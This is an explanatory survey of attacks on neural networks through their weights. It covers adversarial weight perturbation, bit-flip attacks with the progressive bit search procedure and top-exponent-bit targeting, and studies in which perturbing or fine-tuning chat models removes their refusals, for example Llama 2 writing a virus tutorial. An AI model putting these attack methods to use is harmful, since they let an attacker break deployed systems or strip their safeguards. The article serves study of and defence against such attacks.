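# Adversarial weight perturbations and bit-flip attacks on neural networks

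## What does it mean to attack a network through its weights?

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. A weight perturbation is any change to those numbers, written as $w$ becoming $w + v$, and an attack through the weights is a perturbation chosen to cause harm. A bit-flip attack inverts a few selected bits in the memory that holds the weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a training method that uses harmful perturbations defensively. The trainer makes small changes to the inputs and all the weights, choosing the most damaging changes available, then updates the network so that such changes do less damage.

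Weight attacks attract interest because a few chosen changes can ruin a network that tolerates a good deal of accidental damage. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) notes that people took this tolerance as a sign that attackers would struggle too. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1%. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single chosen flip reduces several large language models to near-zero accuracy.

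### The loss and its two gradients

A network is a function, $f(x; w)$. Here $x$ is the input (the pixels of a photo, say), $w$ is the whole list of weights, and the output is a prediction, such as a score for each possible label. The loss $L$ is a single number for how badly the predictions miss the right answers, usually averaged over many examples. Its gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_w L$, gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training consists of computing this gradient and taking a small step the other way:

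$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The trainer repeats this a great many times. "Ordinary training" will mean just this procedure, gradient descent on a loss, with no attacker and no deliberate search for harmful weights.

The same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which measures how the loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes the standard attack on a classifier as the training procedure, except that it takes the gradient with respect to the input and increases the loss instead of reducing it. In his example, a good model recognizes a photo of a tabby cat, but after a change too faint for people to notice, it labels the photo guacamole with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,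 Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this an evasion attack and the altered photo an adversarial example.

An attack through the weights changes the network itself and leaves its input unaltered. The attacker can use the same gradient as the trainer, $\nabla_w L$, but change the weights in the direction that increases the loss. A changed weight stays in memory and affects the calculation for every later input, whereas a doctored photo causes an error only on that photo. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) describe the input perturbation as a "local" worst case, found separately for each example, and the weight perturbation as a "global" one, found for many examples together.

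Although a network uses its weights in every calculation, changing them need not make every answer wrong, and an attacker may prefer that most answers stay right. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a classifier output whatever label the attacker wants. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the owner will notice. Attackers often plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, but someone who controls the weights can add one directly.

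### How small is a small change?

Anyone can ruin a network by overwriting all its weights, so the interesting attacks work within a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change. Researchers measure this size in three main ways, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

One way to measure the size of an attack is to count the bits it flips. Rakin and colleagues limit this number, which suits an attacker for whom each flip takes effort. It does not directly limit how far a weight moves.

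Another measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change to any single weight. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let every weight change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, and in some experiments they also limited how many weights could change.

The budget in AWP is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, relative to the length of the weights in the same layer:

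$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|$$

Here $l$ labels the layer and $\gamma$ is a small fraction. Wu and colleagues give two reasons for setting the limit relative to the layer's weights. First, weights in one layer may be much larger than weights in another, so no fixed limit suits both. Second, in networks built from the common ReLU unit (which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but a fixed limit would affect the two versions differently.

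Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how we measure it. A single flipped bit is a tiny change if we count bits, yet it can change a weight's value enormously. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) alters nearly every weight, but the perturbation as a whole has a small norm. A network may therefore be fragile when perturbations are limited by one measure and look robust when they are limited by another, so whether weight space is benign may depend on the measure.

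Sun and colleagues found that a network can be vulnerable to one kind of weight change but not another. They trained the same design of image classifier, ResNet-34, on two collections of photos. When they moved every weight by 0.001 in the direction the gradient indicated, the accuracy of the version trained on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) fell from 94.3% to 36.1%, and that of the version trained on the larger ImageNet fell from 72.5% to 22.2%. When they instead moved only 100 weights, but by 1 each, the ImageNet network's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while the CIFAR-10 network's did not meaningfully change.

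The failed search is only weak evidence that the second network is safe against changes to a few weights, because the method computes the slope once, at the starting point, and that slope is an unreliable guide to the effect of a change as large as 1. Using a more thorough search, Rakin and colleagues needed only 6 to 31 bit flips to reduce other networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, to guessing.

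### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on how the computer stores numbers. Engineers mostly train networks in floating point, often with 32 bits per weight. To save memory and computation, they then frequently quantize the network, storing each weight as a small integer, typically of 8 bits and sometimes of 4, and multiplying it by a scale factor shared across the layer. In the scheme that Rakin and colleagues use, the scale factor for 8 bits is the layer's largest weight divided by 127.

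The integers use two's complement, in which the lower seven bits count as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts as $-128$. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is $-128 + 5 = -123$. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, show 85 turning into $-43$ in the same way. Flipping the top bit always changes the weight by 128 steps, which is the most a single flip can change it and slightly more than the largest weight in the layer.

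Flipping one bit of a floating-point weight can change it by many orders of magnitude. A 32-bit float stores a number in base-two scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits (the mantissa). The number 0.5 is $1.0 \times 2^{-1}$. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so $-1$ becomes 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits changes the stored exponent to 254, which stands for $2^{127}$, so the weight becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

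| Format | Before | Bit flipped | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 5 | top | −123 |
| 8-bit integer | 5 | lowest | 4 |
| 32-bit float | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit float | 0.5 | top exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit float | 0.5 | lowest mantissa | about 0.50000006 |

Mantissa flips are bounded. A flip in the exponent multiplies or divides the weight by $2^{2^j}$, where $j$ is the bit's position counted from zero, as *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) sets out. For the top bit $j$ is 7, and the factor is $2^{128}$. Whether the flip multiplies or divides depends on whether the bit was 0 or 1 to begin with. In 0.5 the six bits after the top one are all 1, so flipping any of them merely shrinks the weight. The top bit is the dangerous one, and it is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. (For numbers from 1 up to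 2 the result is not even a finite number.)

*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports this happening in hardware. A single electromagnetic pulse widened the range of one block of weights in an image classifier from between −1.04 and 0.76 to roughly $\pm 3.4 \times 10^{38}$. One weight of that size can overwhelm all the later computations that depend on it.

An attacker who can flip bits in floating-point weights hardly needs to choose which weight to target. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of a randomly picked weight was enough to break their classifier, so they turned to quantized networks as the harder target. Hong and colleagues estimated that in most of the floating-point classifiers they studied, 40 to 50% of the weights contained a bit whose flip would cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Storing the weights of a digit-reading network at low precision reduced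 that share to 1 or 2%. Much of the fragility in the floating-point case therefore comes from the number format rather than from what the network has learned.

Flipping a single bit can still break a quantized network, as a toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two output scores and 4-bit weights. Given the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The final scores are 0 and about −0.14, so the network picks the first label. The weight that produces the second score is stored as 1111, which is −1 in the 4-bit code and stands for −1/7. Flipping its top bit gives 0111, which is 7 and stands for 1. The second score is now 1, so the network picks the second label. The change is "global" in the sense that the network will also pick the second label for every other input that activates only the second hidden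 neuron.

An example with invented but realistic figures shows how a bit flip differs from an AWP perturbation. Suppose a layer has a million weights with a typical size of 0.1 and a largest weight of 0.635. The layer's length is then about 100, and one 8-bit step is worth 0.005. Turning a stored 5 into −123 moves one weight from 0.025 to −0.615, which is a huge change for that weight but only 0.64% of the layer's length. If an AWP perturbation with $\gamma$ = 1% is spread evenly, every weight moves by 0.001. This is a fifth of a step, so rounding to the 8-bit grid would erase the whole perturbation. The two changes are comparable in length but distributed very differently across the weights, and a result about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

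### Who perturbs weights, and why

Attackers, researchers and trainers all look for weight changes that harm a network, but for different reasons. An attacker has some access to the memory where the network runs. Hong and colleagues imagine one who rents space on the same cloud machine as the victim and uses Rowhammer, a memory fault in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. A researcher wants to measure the harm, which Sun and colleagues define as the largest rise in loss that any change within a given budget can cause. They estimate it with the gradient because random trials almost never come near it. A trainer using adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks for the worst nearby change and trains against it, so that the network keeps working when its weights change.

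All three search for harmful changes to the weights, while ordinary training does not. Carlini's rule is that if a determined adversary cannot make something happen, it will not happen by chance either. The converse does not hold, because a successful attack shows that a harmful setting of the weights lies nearby, but not whether the weights would ever reach it without an attack. Sun and colleagues describe the surroundings of a trained network as "generally flattish except for certain steep directions", along which a short move raises the loss greatly. That description is consistent with two quite different explanations of why ordinary training seldom ends in disaster.

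There are two accounts of why ordinary training doesn't run into harmful weight settings. On the first, nearly all the settings around a trained network work about as well as the one training found, and harmful ones are so rare that a process not aimed at finding them can change the weights safely. On the second, harmful settings are only a short step away in some directions, but gradient descent is never aimed at them because every step is meant to lower the loss. Training would then be safe only as long as lowering the loss also avoids harm.

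## Why does random damage do so little and chosen damage so much?

A network with 100 million weights can change in 100 million independent directions, and only a small share of them raise the loss steeply. A random perturbation is spread over all of them, so very little of it lies along the steep ones, while a chosen perturbation of the same size lies entirely along them. A few lines of calculus predict how much more the chosen perturbation raises the loss, and experiments on trained networks mostly confirm the prediction.

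### A random change hardly points uphill

For a small perturbation $v$, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(w+v) - L(w) \approx g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that gives the curvature (how fast the slope changes along each direction). When $v$ is short, the $g$ term matters more than the $H$ term, unless the gradient is close to zero.

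Suppose the budget is a length $e$. The product $g \cdot v$ equals $e$ times the gradient's length $G$ times the cosine of the angle between the two. It is largest when $v$ points straight along the gradient, where the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by $eG$. Sun and colleagues compare this worst case with the average over all directions. For every $v$ there is an equally likely $-v$ whose slope term has the opposite sign, so the slope term averages out to zero and only the curvature term remains. If the direction is random, each of the $k$ weights has an average squared change of $e^2/k$, and the changes to different weights are uncorrelated, so only the diagonal of $H$ contributes:

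$$\text{worst} \approx eG \qquad\qquad \text{average} \approx \frac{e^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{k}$$

The fraction $\mathrm{tr}(H)/k$ is the average curvature. Halving the perturbation size $e$ halves the worst-case damage but quarters the average damage, so the ratio between them grows as perturbations get smaller.

Random perturbations typically change the loss very little individually, not just on average, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Take $k$ perpendicular axes, one of them along the gradient. The squared cosines between any direction and these axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to lie near any of the axes, so each squared cosine averages $1/k$, and the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For 100 million weights, that is 1 in 10,000. If the gradient has length 1 and the perturbation has length 0.1, a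 perturbation chosen to follow the gradient raises the loss by 0.1, while a typical random one changes it by 0.00001, up or down.

Trying many random directions helps very little. The cosines follow a bell curve of width $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the largest in a million tries is only about 0.0005. A cosine of 0.001, which is still a poor match, would turn up less than once in $10^{22}$ tries.

Sun and colleagues checked this on a language model with 10,000 random perturbations of length 0.0005. In 99.5% of the trials, the loss changed by less than 0.00007. They estimate that a step of the same length along the gradient would raise the loss by 0.044, more than 600 times as much. The random changes had nearly three times the effect the formula predicts, but that error is small compared with the difference between random and gradient steps.

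The same square root appears inside a single neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and every weight changes by 0.001. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.03, compared with 1 if all the signs agree.

Later layers can enlarge the error. In 2021 Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a ceiling on this growth for simple layered networks. If every weight in one hidden layer may move by up to $\epsilon$, the gap between the scores of labels $i$ and $j$ can change by at most

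$$\epsilon \cdot \|z\|_1 \cdot \Big(\prod_{m} R_m\Big) \cdot \|W_i - W_j\|_1$$

Here $z$ is the layer's input, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the final-layer weights for the two labels. The product runs over the hidden layers in between, and $R_m$ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in layer $m$. These sums are often well above 1, so the upper bound grows quickly with depth. The change in a real network may be far smaller, but the formula shows how a small coordinated change in an early layer can become a large one at the output.

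### At a minimum, curvature decides

Training pushes the gradient towards zero, and at an exact minimum the rise in loss depends on curvature alone. The Hessian of a network with $k$ weights has $k$ perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with its own curvature (its eigenvalue). The worst move of length $e$ goes along the direction with the largest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, and raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}e^2$. A random move of the same length raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\lambda}e^2$ on average, where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average curvature.

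Take a network with 1,000 weights at a minimum, where one direction has a curvature of 1,000 and the other 999 have a curvature of 0.1. For a move of length 0.1:

- In the worst case the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 5$.
- The average curvature is $(1{,}000 + 99.9)/1{,}000 \approx 1.1$, so the average rise is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0055$.

The worst-case move raises the loss by 5, about 900 times the average of 0.0055 for a random move. Most of that average comes from the single steep direction, and a move that misses it raises the loss by only 0.0005. With 100 million directions, only one of them steep, the worst case stays at 5 while the average falls to about 0.0005. A network can therefore look increasingly robust in random tests while its worst case does not improve.

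The gap looks much smaller when measured by the distance needed to do the same harm. Because the loss rises with the square of the distance, a random move needs a length of about 3 to raise the loss by 5 on average. That is 30 times the length of the chosen move, even though the chosen move does 900 times as much harm at equal length.

The gradient is zero at the minimum, but trained networks are rarely at an exact minimum, and a short distance away the gradient reveals the steep directions. If the weights are displaced from the minimum by $d$, the gradient is $Hd$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so its component along each direction is the displacement multiplied by the curvature. In the example, a typical small displacement in a random direction gives a gradient that points almost exactly along the steep direction (the cosine is above 0.9999). An attacker can therefore find where the curvature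 is from one gradient, without computing the Hessian.

### The same change with different signs

Sun and colleagues compared a random perturbation with a chosen one, both of which change every weight by the same amount $\epsilon$. The signs of the changes are random in the first and come from the gradient in the second. The two perturbations have the same length, the same largest change and the same number of altered weights, so any difference in the damage comes from the signs.

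They tried both on the two ResNet-34 image classifiers and three language tasks. A Transformer translated German into English, a small feed-forward network worked out the grammatical structure of sentences, and an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) predicted the next word in English text.

| Network and measure | Undamaged | Random, 0.001 | Chosen, 0.001 | Random, 0.01 | Chosen, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
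| ResNet-34, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (accuracy, %) | 94.3 | 94.3 | 36.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| Transformer, translation (BLEU score) | 35.3 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 34.8 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward parser (correct links, %) | 87.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| LSTM, next word (log perplexity, lower is better) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.52 |

(Where a damaged network has the same score as the undamaged one, the two differ by less than 0.1.)

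At 0.001, random signs have no visible effect on any of the networks, while the gradient's signs ruin both image classifiers. Even at 0.0001, the gradient's signs lower the ImageNet network's accuracy by ten points. Larger random perturbations also do damage. At 0.01 they cut ImageNet accuracy to 30.3%, and at 0.1 they destroy every network except the LSTM.

In all five networks, the chosen perturbation did about as much harm as a random one at least ten times its size. This factor of ten compares sizes rather than harm, so it is not directly comparable to the earlier ratios in the hundreds and thousands. In the 1,000-weight example, a 900-fold gap in harm corresponded to a 30-fold gap in distance.

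The LSTM is much sturdier than the other networks. Chosen perturbations do not measurably harm it until they reach 0.01, and even then the harm is mild. Its uncertainty about the next word rises from the equivalent of choosing among 70 words to choosing among 92. At 0.1, a random perturbation raises log perplexity only to 4.43, while a chosen one raises it to 13.25, which is worse than guessing at random among the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. Sun and colleagues do not explain why the LSTM is sturdier, but since their budget is a fixed amount per weight, the size of its original weights may be part of the reason.

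Because the ImageNet training set was so large, Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on the same validation images that they used to measure accuracy, which makes the attack look stronger. They used training data for the other networks, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy collapsed in much the same way, so this overlap cannot account for the main result.

Some parts of a network are more fragile than others. Sun and colleagues found that normalization layers, which rescale and shift the signals passing through, were the most sensitive in both ResNet-34 and the Transformer. This makes sense because a single weight in such a layer affects a whole channel of signals. Convolutional layers, which reuse each weight all over the image, were more sensitive than fully connected ones. Sensitivity also depended on a layer's position in the network. Sun and colleagues changed 100 weights in one of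 the CIFAR-10 network's four blocks of layers, and the changes had a combined length of 100. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 14% when the weights were in any of the first three blocks, but only to 92.5% when they were in the last.

### How many directions are steep?

The worked example assumed one steep direction among 1,000, and measured curvatures follow roughly that pattern. In early studies of small two-layer classifiers, Levent Sagun and colleagues found that nearly all the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero. A few were large and clearly separated from the rest, and there were about one fewer of these than the number of classes the network had to distinguish.

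Checking this on a realistic network is hard, because for 10 million weights the Hessian has 100 trillion entries. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by random vectors, which can be done without writing it out. The estimate was almost perfect on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, and they then applied the method to ImageNet classifiers.

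In experiments on networks without batch normalization, large isolated eigenvalues appeared early in training, and the gradient was surprisingly concentrated in the corresponding directions. This fits the argument that a gradient near a minimum points along the steep directions. In networks with batch normalization, both effects almost disappeared.

ResNet-34 falls under that exception because it uses batch normalization, yet it is still easy to wreck, so isolated steep directions cannot fully explain its fragility. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ argument requires only a nonzero gradient. A change of 0.001 to every weight is also large enough that the curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide to where the network ends up. Sun and colleagues' description of a fairly flat neighbourhood with certain steep directions is a fair summary of what happens to the loss, but "steep" can mean a large gradient,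 high curvature, or a sharp rise in the loss farther away that neither the local gradient nor the local curvature would reveal.

### Basins in large language models

Researchers have since looked for the same split in large language models, often measuring behavior rather than loss. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights in random directions, scaling each layer's change to the length of its weights. After each change they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. The models stayed as safe as before close to the original weights, but safety collapsed suddenly beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". Accuracy on exam questions changed more gradually, and on two of three subjects it was slightly better a short distance from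 the original weights.

At the edge of the basin, a random perturbation can remove a safeguard and leave the rest of the model working, but it has to be far larger than the changes used in adversarial weight perturbation. After a change in one random direction that was a quarter as long as the weight vector, Llama 2 could still do arithmetic word problems in fluent English, but it began to write a tutorial on creating viruses when asked for one. After a change of the same size in the opposite direction, it still refused. When the change was half as long as the weight vector, the model produced gibberish in both directions.

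A wide safety basin does not show that a model is protected, because researchers measure basins along random directions. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, defines the safety basin as the set of sufficiently safe points within a bounded region of a plane spanned by two random directions. A model with a wide basin can still lose its safety abruptly along any direction outside that plane, and nearly all directions lie outside it. Peng and colleagues scored Llama 2's basin at 85 on their scale and that of Vicuna, another chat model, at 73. Yet after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 90% of the 80 harmful requests and Vicuna with 95%.

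Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of changing a model's weights in typical and worst-case directions. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. For the typical case, they added random noise to every weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a spread of 0.001 did not change the safety score, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores were stable up to 0.0015. Coding declined slowly at first, from 88% to 74% at a spread of 0.004, and was gone by 0.006. For the worst case, they used gradients to search for the most damaging change of the same length. In every model, all the abilities were gone at the smallest step they plotted.

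Chen and colleagues found flat basins for every ability, while Peng and colleagues found a gradual decline for everything except safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how performance was measured. A pass-or-fail score doesn't change until an answer flips, whereas a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers shifts smoothly. The loss can therefore already be rising within a flat basin. They still argue that the pass-or-fail threshold doesn't fully explain the basins, because noisy copies of a model all refused a harmful request, though in different words.

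They also estimate, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged. They give the noise for this as 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with a coding score of zero at 0.006. Even a much stronger version of the claim would not cover the worst case. Their sample of 100,000 directions is too small to detect a kind of direction that comes up once in $10^{22}$ tries.

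Basins widen with model size and with training. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in a model with half a billion weights, while the basin around a 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as the one around the 7-billion-weight model. In a small model they trained themselves, the basin grew steadily during training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports extremely high sharpness early in the training of 170-million-weight models, when large steps can make the loss spike. So a network seems to acquire its tolerance of random noise partly through training.

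### How much does a basin guarantee?

A basin does give some protection against chosen changes, and Chen and colleagues calculate how much. Imagine adding random noise of spread $\sigma$ to every weight and averaging the model's score over many noisy copies. Now shift the original weights by a short distance in any direction, including the worst. The shifted cloud of noisy copies still overlaps almost completely with the old one, so the average score cannot have changed much. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can fall by at most

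$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the length of the shift. The guarantee holds against every direction, but it covers the average of the noisy copies and not the original model on its own.

The guarantee also covers only a small part of the basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues take a noise level of 0.003, at which the safety score still averages at least 0.9. Noise of that level in 7 billion weights has a total length of about 251, which they treat as the basin's radius, but the guarantee extends to a distance of only about 0.01. The gap arises because noise of spread $\sigma$ has length $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, while the guarantee reaches a distance of the order of $\sigma$, and $\sqrt{k}$ is about 84,000 for this model.

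In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, fine-tuning on harmful requests moved the weights by 0.071, which is outside the guaranteed distance but less than a three-thousandth of the basin's radius. When they moved the weights in the direction that such fine-tuning takes, the model quickly became unsafe but largely kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The weights had hardly moved compared with random noise, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether a change is harmless.

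Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about fine-tuning on harmless data. They argue that it can do no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model and noise is undirected. Their own measurements on a 127-million-weight model suggest otherwise for changes of equal length. Random noise of 0.01 per weight raised the loss on the original training text from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on a different collection of web text raised it to 4.90, although it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. This direction did much more harm than a random one, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. Models trained to withstand noise also forgot less during fine-tuning, so the two kinds of robustness are related, but the damage from random noise is a poor guide to the damage from fine-tuning.

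### Random changes that help

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes to the weights of large language models often improve them, whereas the discussion so far has treated such changes as harmless at best. They added noise with a spread of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and counted how many noisy copies beat the original at a given task. The share rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most of the copies beat the original.

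Gan and Isola scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry, and copies that did well on one task often did badly on another. In larger models, a copy's rank on one task was a weaker predictor of its rank on the others. Gan and Isola then built a training method that generates thousands of noisy copies, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, but the voting makes each answer take 50 times as much compute.

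Some of the improvement is only in the format of the answers. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 50 noisy copies of a 3-billion-weight model scored 86.7% by voting. Of that score, 12.3 percentage points came from problems the original model had got wrong, and another 19.0 came from problems it had solved but whose answers it had written in a format the marking program rejected.

This is consistent with the finding that a random direction barely aligns with any particular one, because the noise is very long. Its alignment with a given direction shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, but its length grows as $\sqrt{k}$, so noise of 0.005 per weight moves the model by about 0.005 along any given direction, however many weights there are. If a task's performance has a slope at the trained weights, a move of that size can be enough to matter, and about half of all random directions point toward better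 performance.

Individual tasks can have such slopes even when the training loss has none. Suppose that the training loss is the average of the losses on two tasks, and that their gradients at the trained weights are $g$ and $-g$. The average has no slope, so training stops changing the weights, but a small step along $g$ still makes one task worse and the other better. Gan and Isola likewise point out that pretraining averages over many tasks, so the average loss can have a flat minimum even if the loss on each task varies sharply there. In a toy version of the experiment, a small network trained on several kinds of curve was surrounded in weight space by specialists, which are networks that do better on particular tasks. This was not true of a network trained only on straight lines or of an untrained one.

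This only partly supports the view that the neighbourhood of a trained network is benign. It supports the claim that most nearby settings work about as well as the original overall, and adds that many are better at something. But it weakens the inference from a flat loss to nearly unchanged behaviour, because particular abilities can rise and fall while their average stays the same. None of Gan and Isola's seven tasks tests for harmful behaviour, so their results do not show how common harmful specialists are among the noisy copies. A random change can produce one, as Peng and colleagues found when their altered Llama 2 stayed fluent but no longer refused to write about viruses.

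## How do attackers find the few bits that break a network?

There are about $10^{94}$ ways to choose 13 bits from the 93 million in a ResNet-18 image classifier, too many for an attacker to try, and random picks almost never do much harm. Attackers can narrow the choice with the gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible flip in a single calculation. These estimates can be wrong because the gradient describes tiny changes, while a flipped bit can change a weight by a large amount. The standard search for quantized networks combines the gradient with trial and error. Since 2024, researchers have also found shortcuts that need no gradient, and in one case no knowledge of the weights.

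### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues called their 2019 method progressive bit search, and later papers still use it as a baseline. The attacker has to know the weights and have a small batch of typical inputs, by default 256 images for ImageNet. The images need no labels because the attacker treats the undamaged network's outputs as the right answers. The loss then measures how far the damaged network's outputs are from those answers.

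Each round normally flips one bit for good:

1. The attacker runs the batch through the network, computes the gradient of the loss and works out a score for every bit.
2. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the best score, runs the batch again, records the loss and restores the bit.
3. The attacker compares the losses recorded for the different layers and repeats the flip that gave the highest one, this time without restoring it.
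4. The next round starts from the damaged network, with a fresh gradient.

The score estimates how much a flip would change the loss:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \times \Delta w$$

The first factor is the gradient for the weight that contains the bit, and $\Delta w$ is how much the flip would change that weight.

In an invented example, two weights belong to a layer where one step on the 8-bit scale is worth 0.005. Weight A is stored as 5 (00000101) and has a gradient of −3. Weight B is stored as −20 (11101100) and has a gradient of −8. Both gradients are negative, so lowering either weight raises the loss.

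| Weight | Bit flipped | Stored value after | Change in weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top | −123 | −0.64 | +1.92 |
| A | next | 69 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| B | top | 108 | +0.64 | −5.12 |
| B | next | −84 | −0.32 | +2.56 |

Flipping B's top bit would have the largest effect, but it would lower the loss, because the bit is already 1 and flipping it raises the weight. Rakin and colleagues rule out such flips. Of the remaining flips, the one in B's next bit scores highest, so it becomes the layer's candidate, even though it moves its weight only half as far as flipping A's top bit would.

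The score assumes that the loss keeps the same slope over the whole jump, which is unlikely for a jump of 64 steps, so the attacker tests each candidate. If the flip in B raises the measured loss by 0.9 and the candidate from another layer raises it by 1.4, the attacker keeps the second flip. Testing takes one run of the batch per layer, so a round on ResNet-18 needs about twenty runs instead of 93 million.

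On ImageNet, the search reduced ResNet-18 to guessing with a median of 13 flips over five trials, whereas 100 random flips hardly affected it. The search needed 17 flips for the older AlexNet and 11 each for the larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so extra weights gave no protection. Storing the weights of CIFAR-10 networks in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 did not consistently change the number of flips needed.

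In VGG16, a plain stack of layers trained on CIFAR-10, flips did far more damage in the first layer than in the last. When Rakin and colleagues confined the search to the first layer, 20 flips reduced the network's accuracy to chance, whereas with 20 flips in the last layer it still classified 84.6% of the images correctly. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through the later layers. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, the search spread its flips more evenly.

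Recomputing the gradient between flips also seems to help. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, tested this on a floating-point VGG network that read handwritten digits, keeping every weight within its original range. The network lost 8% of its accuracy when they chose all 70 flips from one gradient, and 84% when they chose seven at a time over ten rounds, recomputing the gradient each round. Some of the difference may come from spreading the flips over more layers, because each round altered only one layer.

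### Floating-point networks hardly need a search

Also in 2019, Hong and colleagues tested every bit of every weight in eight small digit-reading networks, one at a time, by flipping the bit, measuring the accuracy and restoring the bit. The same test on VGG16 for ImageNet, which has 138 million weights, would have taken 942 days, so for five ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights.

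Hong and colleagues estimated from these tests that close to half the weights in most floating-point networks are vulnerable, meaning that flipping one bit in such a weight can make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. For three of the ImageNet networks, the share stayed near half even when they counted only losses of more than 80%.

The damaging flip was nearly always in the top exponent bit, and only when it changed from 0 to 1, which makes the weight enormous. The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because the effect depends on the weight's sign. An enormous positive weight usually sends an enormous signal onward, while an enormous negative weight usually produces a negative signal, which the common ReLU unit turns into zero. To test this explanation, Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one digit-recognition network with a unit that lets negative signals through,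 and the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

The vulnerable share can be far from half, however. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, repeated the test on six networks, most of them designed for small devices, and found vulnerable shares from 9.6% to 65%. For flips that removed at least half the accuracy, the shares ranged from 0.24% to 51%.

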